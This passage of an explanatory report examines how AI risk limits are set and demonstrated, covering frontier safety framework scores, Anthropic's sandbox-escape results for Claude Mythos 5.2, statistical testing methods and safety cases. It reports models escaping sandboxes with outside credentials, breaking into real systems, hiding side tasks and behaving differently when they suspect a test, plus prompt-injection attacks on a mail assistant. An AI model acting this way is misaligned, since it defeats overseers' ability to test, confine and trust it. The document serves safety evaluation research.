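| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
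| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Outsiders therefore had no adequate statement of tolerance to check a company's safeguards against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that the companies themselves may be unable to show that their safeguards are good enough.

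The peer ceiling for analysing risks is the lowest of the four. A company with weak governance could copy most of what it needs from its rivals, but no company had yet published a good way to relate its thresholds to an amount of risk. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and a capability threshold doesn't protect against a danger the company hasn't thought of.

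The researchers scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did, and checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. A careful company with a short document would therefore score badly. The criteria come from a framework that Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues proposed. Campos also worked on the assessment, so the scores reflect the assessors' own view of what companies should do, and assessors with different priorities might rank the companies differently. Every company did badly on risk tolerance, so that finding doesn't depend much on the weights.

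### From 3.1 per cent to "low"

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how a company judges a model's risk from test results. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reported how often the model broke out of a sandbox meant to confine it.

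Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, or about 56 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 per cent. With this many scenarios, chance could move either figure by almost a percentage point, so the difference between the two models could be chance. The improvement over earlier Mythos models is far too large for that.

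The rate and the rating have not moved together. The table sets Anthropic's ratings during 2026 beside the sandbox results published in November.

| Date of rating | Models | Rating of misalignment risk | Sandbox result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not in the comparison |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low | 39% |
| August | Mythos 5 and others | Low | 39% for Mythos 5 |
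| September | Mythos 5.1 | Low | 21% |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low | 3.1% |

In June, Anthropic corrected its summary rating for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. By August, the rating had worsened to "low". By November, the escape rate had fallen to about a twelfth of the Mythos 5 figure, but the rating stayed at "low".

The rating reflects how sure Anthropic is, as well as how its models behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the rating is no longer "very low" because Anthropic became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.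 The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is roughly one incident per 120 million transcripts, but the figure means little because the model probably had no way to reach the internet in most of them. The company reasonably lowered its confidence after the incidents, even though a better sandbox score would seem to justify raising it.

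The rating is based on an eight-claim argument that Anthropic set out in August. For Mythos 5.2, the company explained what had changed instead of writing a new argument. The last column follows thezvi's account.

| Claim in the August report | Effect of Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection | Weaker |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Unchanged |
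| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is present in all situations is very unlikely | Weaker |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low | Weaker |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Unchanged |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | Unchanged |
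| 7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Unchanged |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Unchanged |

Severe misalignment is unlikely, and if it exists, the safeguards will probably stop it from causing a catastrophe. This is somewhat like the layers of protection at a chemical plant. Anthropic considers its conclusions overdetermined, meaning they would hold without some of their support, so the rating stays the same even though three claims have weakened.

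The layers can fail together. A model with stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes could hide its misalignment during testing, which would undermine claims 3 and 4, and evade monitoring, which would undermine claims 5 and 6. Claim 1 guards against this common-cause failure, but it is one of the claims that Mythos 5.2 weakens. Anthropic lists underestimating covert abilities among the limitations of its August report. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

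The sandbox result bears most directly on claim 2, since leaving the sandbox is misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about. To estimate harm from the 3.1 per cent rate, the company would need to know how often the opportunity arises in real use and how bad the consequences would be. Suppose it runs ten million tasks a year, and in one out of 100,000 the sandbox has a hole and the model can't finish the task without using it. Out of those 100 opportunities, Mythos 5.2 would escape about three times and Mythos 5 about 39 times. The percentage doesn't measure how serious the three escapes would be, which could range from exposing some test files to giving the model access to a hospital's network.

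Anthropic's claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where a calculation of this kind would need numbers. Words may be more honest than invented numbers, but they make it hard to tell what escape rate would have changed the verdict. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but he uses the word "vibes" to describe how Anthropic judges whether a new model crosses its thresholds. He also worries that if the company only explains what has changed since last time, it could dismiss one small weakening after another until the original argument no longer holds.

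A company could fix part of this with little effort by stating beforehand what result would make it reconsider. Anthropic might have written that a rate above 10 per cent in the weakened sandbox would rule out a rating of "low". That threshold would be partly arbitrary, but readers could ask for the reasons behind it, and the company couldn't choose it after seeing the result.

### Models that suspect a test

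The sandbox rate may also poorly predict behaviour outside tests. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Some of the evidence comes from examining the model's internal states. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's belief that it was being tested had influenced an actual choice. The belief had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the belief makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

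Suspecting a test could have a large effect on the measured escape rate. Suppose the model suspected a test in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios and never escaped in those. The rate in the other 57 per cent would then be 5.4 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent overall. If it suspected a test in 90 per cent of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31 per cent. These are illustrations, since the 43 per cent comes from a different set of tests. Suspicion could also raise the measured rate, if the model concluded that escaping was what the test required.

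In the cybersecurity incidents, the models had reason to believe they were in a simulation, and they broke into real systems. So believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model more careful, and a model that wrongly believes this in real use could be dangerous. A company that wants to use a failure rate from tests to make a claim about risk needs to measure both how much this belief makes a model more careful and how much it makes it less careful.

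### Risk compared with what competitors already offer

Several of the twelve companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Under a marginal-risk clause, a company assesses how much danger its model adds to what already exists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

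This view has a good argument behind it. If every library has a book with the same dangerous instructions, an AI company prevents little harm by refusing to repeat them, and it may turn away students with honest reasons to ask. A careful company that withdraws alone may also lose its customers to a careless one. This concern was part of Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its promise to hold back models unilaterally.

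The total risk can climb even if each company adds only a little. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe involving AI starts at one in 1,000, and each release may raise the current level by up to 10 per cent. If each uses the full allowance, the risk is 2.6 times the original after ten releases and about 17 times after 30. Every company has still kept to its rule, because each compared its model with a world that already included the earlier ones.

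The rule can also fail without any growth. If five companies offer the same dangerous help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would turn to the other four. Each company's marginal risk is about zero, yet together they are responsible for all the harm. No company can detect this problem by calculating its own marginal risk, or solve it by acting alone.

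The French principle for trains and trams also compares a new system with existing ones, but it doesn't let risk grow from one generation to the next. A marginal-risk clause allows each new system to be slightly worse than existing ones, and these small increases in risk add up.

A fixed baseline would stop the compounding. OpenAI uses one for part of its biological threshold, which compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. A company therefore can't excuse the risk of a 2026 model by pointing to a rival's 2025 model. The 2021 comparison becomes more artificial each year because attackers have the newer tools, but it measures the whole increase since then.

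Even with a fixed baseline, each company could add the full permitted increase in risk. If 20 developers may each add 10 per cent to the 2021 level of risk, the total could triple. A regulator could instead set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided a total accident rate among failure conditions. The regulator would then need an estimate of how much risk each model contributes, and companies adopted capability thresholds to avoid having to produce that estimate.

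## How to show that a system meets its limit

A limit of one successful attack in 10,000 is of little use to the mail assistant's owners unless they can show that the assistant meets it. The simplest evidence is a long run of test attacks without a leak. That works for this limit but not for aviation's one in a billion. For stricter limits, engineers also need other evidence, such as what they know about the design or how close the system came to failing.

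### The rule of three

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean run would be very lucky, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give the clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound, which solves

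(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the owners need about 30,000 attack trials without a leak, or 29,956 by the exact formula. For looser limits of one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, Srivastava gives exact counts of 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials. The strictest limit in the mail example, one in 100,000, would need about 300,000.

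The 95 per cent is the chance that the test fails an assistant whose true rate is exactly at the limit, not the chance that an assistant that passes meets the limit. An assistant that leaks once in 100,000 attacks, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing because it leaks at least once in 30,000 trials. The owners can reduce that chance by running a longer test that allows some leaks. They need about 47,000 trials to allow one leak and about 63,000 to allow two.

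Testers have to choose the allowance before they start. If they test 14 versions of the assistant, each exactly at the limit, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass by luck. Srivastava requires testers to fix the threshold in advance and to call a claim "unresolved" if the upper bound is above it. An unresolved claim could still be true, but nobody may treat it as proof of safety.

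### What one in a billion would take

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would cut that average to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

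Programmers also fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli checked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so they take longer to find. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that must be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

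Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about an unknown quantity and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose someone has no idea how often a program fails, and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

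t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. For even odds that it will run a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

A company's good track record adds only limited evidence that its next system will meet the limit. If its methods have succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known about them, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. An AI company whose last eight models all met their limits would therefore have a 10 per cent chance of missing the limit with the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

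They concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for showing that complex software meets such extreme requirements. The software might meet them, but nobody could know that before years of use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety integrity level, even though another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

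The lowest failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit for all systems, though other writers had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Where the evidence falls short, a society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a looser requirement for its early years and defend that choice politically.

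The mail assistant is much easier to test than flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second and so can hardly be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach their target in 1.3 years. The assistant receives an attack about every 53 minutes, and its owners could run thousands of test attacks in that time. The owners' 30,000 trials correspond to three years of real attacks.

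### What prior knowledge adds

Suppose the owners have built the assistant so that it loses its sending tools before it reads any untrusted text, as in Dongol's proof. If the proof applies to the software they actually run, they know before testing that planted text can never make the assistant send mail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. It combines road tests with evidence from design and verification, because demonstrating safety from failure-free driving alone could require an infeasible amount of testing.

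In a simple version, the assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is exactly zero. The worst case is that, if the rate is not zero, it lies just above the limit L, where a faulty system is most likely to get through the test. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the assistant meets the limit is then at least

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n)

An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of the proof reaches 95 per cent confidence that the system meets its limit after about 7,500 trials without a failure, a quarter of the usual number. One who is 50 per cent sure needs about 29,000, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs about 51,000.

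Good reasons for the starting belief can therefore replace a lot of testing, but testers who rely on bad reasons will stop too early. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which the product may not match. If an assistant relies only on refusal training, its owners have no comparable reason to believe that its failure rate is zero, so this version of the method would help them little.

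### How AI strains the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, that trials are independent, that testers notice every failure and that the system doesn't change. Each of these is hard to guarantee for ordinary software and harder for AI.

Attackers adapt, as the results for Claude Opus 5 showed, so 30,000 trials without a failure against last year's attacks are weak evidence that a system will resist a new method. Angell, Singhal and colleagues also found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

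Tests are not independent when testers reuse the same material. In Anthropic's browser tests with both safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23 per cent. If the ten attempts in each scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 129 trials, and the bound would be 2.3 per cent. The correct bound is probably between the two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the one before it has failed.

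Some failures are easier to detect than others. A mail server's log reliably shows whether a file has left the organisation. Harmful advice is harder to recognise, and testers usually have another AI model judge the answers. If the judge detects nine failures in ten, the owners need only slightly more clean trials, about 33,000 instead of 30,000. But if the judge always misses some kind of failure, such as data hidden in non-printing characters, more trials won't reveal it. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would also raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 clean trials, and people would have to check each one.

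Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift in conventional software. By 2011, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the number of tests gave way to doubts about the equipment used to run them and the method used to judge the results.

### Updates and expired evidence

AI products also change often. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many companies build on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The mail assistant's model could change the day after its owners finish their 30,000 trials.

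The strict response is to discard the old results after every update. Littlewood and Strigini explain that someone might insist on this because an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new fault may be. The owners could automate the test and repeat it after each update, which would be affordable if each trial cost a few cents. A test that needs skilled human attackers would be much harder to repeat.

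Srivastava proposes rules for deciding whether evidence remains valid after a system changes. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component voids the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to review whether the result still holds. Changes to peripheral components have less effect. Nobody has yet tested these rules in practice, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't account for the combined effect of many small patches.

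The size of a change can also be a poor guide to its effect on an AI system. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, handing some requests to an older model probably made successful attacks rise almost fivefold, but an owner might have classed that feature as peripheral.

Evidence collected before an update may still partly count if engineers can argue that the new version is at least as good. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises conservative Bayesian work on self-driving cars that uses this argument to count failure-free driving from before a change. The argument is reasonable when engineers have replaced one part and understand the effect, but weaker for a retrained language model, whose behaviour may change in ways nobody intended.

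### Models that suspect a test

A test also stops being representative if the model behaves differently when it suspects one, as Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes did in Anthropic's tests.

Suppose the mail assistant's model suspected a test in 96 per cent of the owners' 30,000 trials. Only the other 1,200 would show how the assistant behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if the assistant never failed in those 1,200, the rule of three would support a limit of only one in 400. The owners would need to run 750,000 trials of the same kind to get 30,000 in which the model suspected nothing.

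The owners could instead make the tests more realistic, for example by inserting attacks into copies of real mail. But a model that can spot small inconsistencies may still recognise that it is being tested. Observing the assistant in real use largely avoids this problem, if the owners can detect its failures there.

### The advantage of very large samples

Real use also provides evidence much faster for AI than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli treated 10,000 copies of a system as an extravagant number, but people send language models billions of queries a day, so a developer can collect more experience in a week than an aircraft type accumulates in decades.

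The mail assistant reads a billion messages a year. If it goes a year without accidentally sending a confidential file to the wrong person, the upper bound on the rate of such accidents is three per billion messages. Matching this in a laboratory would be expensive, and real use tests the assistant on the messages that users actually send.

Live use provides evidence about attacks much more slowly than about accidents, because only one message in 100,000 contains an attack. The owners would need three years without a successful attack to collect 30,000 trials, and the assistant and its attackers would change many times in that period. Laboratory tests are therefore a quicker way to learn about attacks, although live records are better for learning about accidents.

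While the owners gather live evidence, the people whose files might leak bear the risk. A staged release limits that risk. The mail assistant's owners could start with a few clients who handle nothing sensitive and add others as it runs without failures, but they should leave the refuges until last. Researchers on self-driving cars call a formal version of this "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, they calculate a conservative probability that the system will get through the next period without a failure, and they expand its use only as far as that probability allows.

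### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

An ordinary test records only whether the system failed, so a near miss counts the same as a comfortable pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use near misses. Because a language model's answers vary, each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that produces a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try.

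They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows in a predictable way as the set gets larger. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
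4. Extend the line to the much larger number of queries expected in real use, and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maximums. In the table's invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is based on the assumption that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

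| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An ordinary test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, one query among 100,000 will probably cause a failure about once in 60 tries, and a user who finds it can keep repeating it.

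Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

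An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable for an early warning but not for showing that a system just meets its limit. If the mail assistant's limit is one in 10,000, its owners would want a forecast below one in 100,000, and even that wouldn't cover cases in which the error is larger. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can skew them. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, so they are better suited to a growing number of ordinary users than to a determined attacker.

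### Measuring rare failures with an unsafe copy

The forecast needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and measuring them directly by sampling many answers takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without trying to get round the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the questions when it gave one answer to each, but complied at least once with 74 per cent when it gave 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

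To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity, collect harmful answers from the copy, and then correct for the fact that the copy gives such answers too often:

estimated failure rate = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy)

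Suppose the unsafe copy gives a particular harmful answer one time in five, while the real model gives it one time in 10,000. Each time the unsafe copy gives that answer, the researchers count it as 1/2,000 of a failure. This lets them observe the failure often and still estimate the real model's rate. They matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

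Rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer so much that a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. Angell and colleagues therefore applied extreme value theory to their estimates from many queries, and could then predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries. Their method addresses one weakness of earlier work, which relied mostly on proxies such as the probability of one specific harmful answer.

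This method also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer such as Anthropic could use it on its own models, but a company that rents a model for its mail assistant could not. The estimates will be unreliable if the unsafe copy rarely fails in the way the real model does. For example, a copy that readily answers dangerous questions may be of little use for estimating how often the real model leaks files.

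### A certificate for a fixed failure probability

Levy and Perl propose a certificate that a regulator or outside auditor could check. In the first stage, a public authority decides what failure probability is acceptable and over what range of inputs. In the second, the developer runs a statistical test to see whether the true rate is below that figure. The test, called RoMA, works on a classifier, such as a vision system that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. An extension called gRoMA combines the results for many inputs. The steps are:

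1. Choose an input that the system classifies correctly, and generate random variations of it within the permitted range, such as the same image with glare or sensor noise.
2. Run each variation through the system and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
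4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence will cross the threshold for a failure.
5. Repeat for a random sample of inputs in the same category and average the results.
6. Add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Grant the certificate only if the total is no higher than the authority's figure.

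Like the forecasts from near misses, the fitted curve lets testers estimate the probability of a failure they have never observed. Even if every wrong answer stayed far below the threshold, the curve would give a small probability that a future one would cross it.

Researchers compared RoMA with exact counts on networks of 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions, and the results agreed to within 1 per cent. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA works on small networks at ordinary failure rates, but not that it can verify a rate of one in a billion, because an error much smaller than 1 per cent could still be millions of times larger than that limit.

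The safety margin creates a further difficulty, which Levy and Perl don't work out. To certify a limit L with Hoeffding's inequality, the margin alone must be no larger than L, so the number of sampled inputs must be at least

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2L²)

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the mail assistant's limit of one in 10,000 and α of 5 per cent, this comes to about 150 million inputs, 5,000 times as many as the rule of three requires. For one in a billion with α of 1 per cent, it comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious, and a different one could reduce these numbers a great deal.

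An example of the scheme is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, divided among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example is a proof of concept and includes no results for a real system. Its limit is per hour, but the test measures a rate per image, so someone would have to convert one into the other before the certificate could show that the system meets its limit.

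The test suits language models less well. When researchers changed random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the confidence scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after transformation. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values, but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of inputs until the scores pass the check, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of altering characters. That would restore the guarantee, but the certificate would then cover word substitutions that users may rarely make, and would leave out typing errors, which are very common.

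The test leaves out attackers, so a certificate could support a claim about the mail assistant's accidents but not about planted instructions. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling could miss a narrow range of inputs where failures are catastrophic.

The first stage is useful even where the second doesn't work, because it stops a developer from choosing a figure that suits its results. Anyone could also repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and if the model failed, that would invalidate the certificate.

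### Safety cases

A test result alone rarely settles whether a system meets its limit. Someone also has to argue that the test was realistic, that the system hasn't changed since, and that nobody has overlooked another way it could fail. A safety case brings these points together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, trains and medical systems later adopted them.

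Many safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the mail assistant, the main claim might be that planted instructions cause no more than one leak a year. The table divides this claim into five smaller ones and lists a doubt about each.

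| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 attacks arrive each year | Samples of incoming mail | Filters may miss the cleverest attacks when counting |
| At most one attack in 10,000 succeeds | 30,000 trials without a leak | Many trials may be variations on a few attacks |
| The trials resemble real attacks | Comparison with attacks found in live mail | Attackers may have changed their methods |
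| The assistant is the same one that the owners tested | Records of every model and software version | The supplier may have updated the model without notice |
| The owners would notice if any of this stopped being true | Test leaks sent through the monitoring system | The monitor may not recognise a new kind of leak |

Safety engineers call a recorded doubt of this kind a defeater. The owners have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They should also add up their uncertainty about the separate claims. If the main claim rests on five others and they are 95 per cent sure of each, they can count on only 75 per cent confidence in the main claim, because each of the five adds up to 5 per cent of doubt. A long argument made of strong steps can therefore be fairly weak overall.

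### Where safety engineers think AI assurance goes wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, think assurance for AI can fail by addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques or communicating badly with the people who rely on it. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that international commitments on advanced AI focus too narrowly on catastrophes caused by malicious users. Bloomfield and Rushby would also examine ordinary uses, where a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

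Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a selection of representative uses alongside the worst cases, partly because engineers can analyse a particular use in enough detail to find out whether their methods work. AI developers could reply that catastrophes deserve the most attention because nobody can reverse them. That is a fair reason to study catastrophes first, but developers can do so and still analyse representative uses.

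Bloomfield and Rushby's more serious criticism is of the techniques developers use. Developers mostly test AI models from the outside, by trying random inputs or employing people to attack them, and Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods "deliver very low confidence". They distinguish between how safe a system is and how sure anyone can be of that, and a critical system needs both a high level of safety and strong grounds for confidence in it. When the tests find a problem, developers usually adjust the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They recommend adding a separate guard that checks the model's actions while it runs and is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.

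Whether "very low" is accurate depends on the limit. It is accurate for one failure in a billion but too harsh for one in 10,000, where outside testing can give 95 per cent confidence if its assumptions hold. Guards work best where someone can state exactly what the system must not do. A rule that no confidential file may leave the organisation is easy to check, but a rule never to give harmful advice is not. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that traditional methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers don't know where customers will use them. They would leave much of the analysis to the companies that build the final products.

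Software-related accidents involving modern aircraft have come from mistakes in the requirements. None has resulted from software that engineers failed to build to its specification, even though they rely mainly on reviews and tests and make little use of formal proof. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not properly handled the failure of a single sensor. A mail assistant could likewise pass 30,000 trials that check only for leaked files and still obey a planted instruction to ask a colleague to approve a payment.

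### The dispute over alignment safety cases

Since 2024, alignment researchers have written safety cases for advanced models. In some, they argue that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, and in others that its developers could stop it from doing harm even if it tried. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this work from the standpoint of safety engineering.

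Their main objection is that such safety cases begin too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one part of the evidence. A safety case for an AI model should therefore start before training, with choices such as removing information about weapons from the training data, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

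Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how the cases are constructed. One case supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two, so a reader can't tell why a low test score should mean that there is no risk. They add that alignment researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the success of such cases in other industries. That justification no longer holds if the researchers leave out the methods those industries used.

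Alignment researchers have a partial answer, because some of the argument for an AI model's safety has to come late. According to Lee and colleagues, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't specify and analyse all of them in advance. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that software keeps up to date by linking each claim to current test results and monitoring. If the mail assistant's attack count passed 10,000, for example, the first claim in its safety case would show as false that day. This deals with changes after release, but not with the earlier stages. Developers can record what data they removed, and why, before they know everything a model will be able to do.

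Other critics doubt that safety cases help at all. Greenblatt, who works on alignment, thinks that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues respond that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that safety engineers have long warned against "paper safety", in which a case approves a decision already made. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, and want the people writing a case to search for defeaters, meaning reasons its argument might fail. This answers the objection in principle, but a company with a release date still has a reason to search half-heartedly, so someone outside the company should search for defeaters too.

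Bowen and colleagues are also concerned that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of British military practice, where evaluation continues until a system leaves service. The misreading is understandable if the AI safety cases people have seen deal mainly with release.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, a diagram of an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, based on its training, release and later monitoring. It covers more of the model's life than the cases they criticise, but many of its results are placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful answers. A developer would have to replace each X with a measurement and explain why the result was good enough.

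## Whether a low probability can make a catastrophic failure acceptable

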